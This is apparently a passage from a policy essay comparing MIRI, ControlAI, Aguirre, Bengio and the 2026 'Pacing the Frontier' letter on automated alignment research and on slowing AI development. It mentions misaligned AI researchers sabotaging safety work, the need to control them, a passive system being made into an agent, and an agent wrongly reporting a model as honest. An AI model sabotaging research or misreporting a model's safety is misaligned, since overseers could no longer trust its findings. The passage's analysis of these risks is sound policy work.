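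One error would be especially serious in safety research. After a few signals inside the model failed to reveal a change in the data, the agent concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An agent that reasoned the same way about deception might run a few tests, find nothing and report that a model was honest.

The study is small, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result does not depend on a single model. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The study is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but provides little evidence about those of 2028. It also cannot show that agents would be useless to a team of people who chose the approach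 and kept the agents from giving up too early.

Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The main difference was that Chen and colleagues' agents could try many methods and see whether a score rose or fell, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. Deciding whether a superintelligence is safe resembles the second task. It is also harder in one respect, because the judges in that experiment had already studied the questions for months, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to align a superintelligence.

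This evidence supports MIRI's view that current systems are too weak to take over alignment research as a whole, but it also suggests that they can do some of it. A plan that stopped agents from repairing known faults would give up help that already seems to work, to guard against a danger that comes mainly from more capable systems.

### The views behind the rules

MIRI's work has the clearest documented link between a view on whether AI can be relied on to do alignment research and a proposed rule. Scher and colleagues discuss automated alignment to explain why a short pause might not be enough, so their doubt about it supports the length of the halt. We can only guess whether the same doubt shaped their limits on training and research. They give other reasons for those limits, and someone who trusted AI with alignment research could still want them.

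Miotti and colleagues give two purposes for ControlAI's strict rule, preventing an intelligence explosion and protecting the plan's other limits. Neither depends on distrusting AI to do alignment research, though the rule's strictness might suggest such distrust. They assign the plan's last phase to humanity, which is compatible with that distrust without being an explicit statement of it. They may have judged that an exemption for safety work would be too easy to abuse.

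Aguirre has objected to having a chain of AI systems align one another and has supported AI-written proofs. Both positions fit his stricter rules for general, autonomous and highly capable systems. But he bases his tiers on how dangerous a system is in any use, so the rules would probably be much the same if he had never considered automated alignment.

The scientists who signed the Beijing statement never published a joint view on the question beyond their support for automating tests under human oversight. In February 2025 one of them, Yoshua Bengio, published a detailed proposal with several colleagues for what they call Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research,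 including AI safety research, or to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm.

Scientist AI, a proposed system with no goals of its own, is meant to avoid the choice MIRI describes between using an aligned AI researcher and controlling a misaligned one. Without goals, it would have no reason to sabotage the research. It is unclear whether developers can build such a system that is capable enough, and whether it would remain without goals. A short program that repeatedly prompted the system for the next action and carried it out could turn it into an agent.

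This proposal and the Beijing red line both keep decisions with people, but it is a guess that they are connected. Different kinds of researchers signed the Beijing statement, and its wording does not rule out research by AI agents.

ControlAI's rule would class Bengio's system as a found system and bar it from a major role in improving AI, however passive it was. MIRI's draft would let developers use the system but might not allow them enough computation to train it. Aguirre would welcome such a tool, though his test of autonomy also covers systems that people could easily turn into agents.

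### Pacing instead of a ban

In July 2026, over a thousand people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing down later, because a company or country that slowed down alone might only fall behind.

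The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures on the letter the day after its release, and the number later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Leike, whose signature shows that someone can work on automating alignment and still want the means to slow AI down. The two aims may even support each other. Another commenter Zvi quotes used to think a short delay was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. If AI makes each month of safety research more productive, a six-month delay is worth more than it was before.

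That argument works only if a slowdown spares alignment research, and the letter does not address whether it should. Its signatories refer to "automated AI development" in general. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract people who disagree about how much to slow down and when.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was an improvement but too soft. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but questioned what better security and oversight would achieve once AI began to improve itself in earnest. One signatory at Google DeepMind seemed to share part of this worry, writing that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will continue to do so when it matters.

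Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the letter's request into policy in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a set of 23 recommendations that IFP published on 6 August. IFP expects that, under the thresholds and incentives Clark summarised, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The authors are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

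Several of the recommendations, such as investing in protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, would speed up defensive work without waiting for a threshold. In the article version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams. The center would also draw up guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies should divide their resources between capability research and work on alignment, monitoring and control.

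Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and signed the letter, welcomed the proposals. He compared AI development today to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments. The plan does not yet provide a brake, because Fist, Khan and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should be. They also report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how countries use their AI chips. They warn that without this technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

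MIRI objects that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for a threshold might discover the right one only after a company has passed it. Supporters of pacing can reply that a government with better information and tested ways of checking compliance could act sooner. Both positions depend on how suddenly AI research speeds up, and IFP notes that the evidence on this is still limited.

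A pacing scheme would also have to distinguish alignment agents from capability agents. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that inspectors could often do so by looking at the tests the agents were trying to improve on, without guessing at anyone's motives. A laboratory that had obtained computing power for honesty research could hardly explain why its agents were trying to raise a programming score. Inspectors would have to repeat the check throughout a project, because Chen and colleagues have published their software and someone could modify it slightly to work on programming tests.
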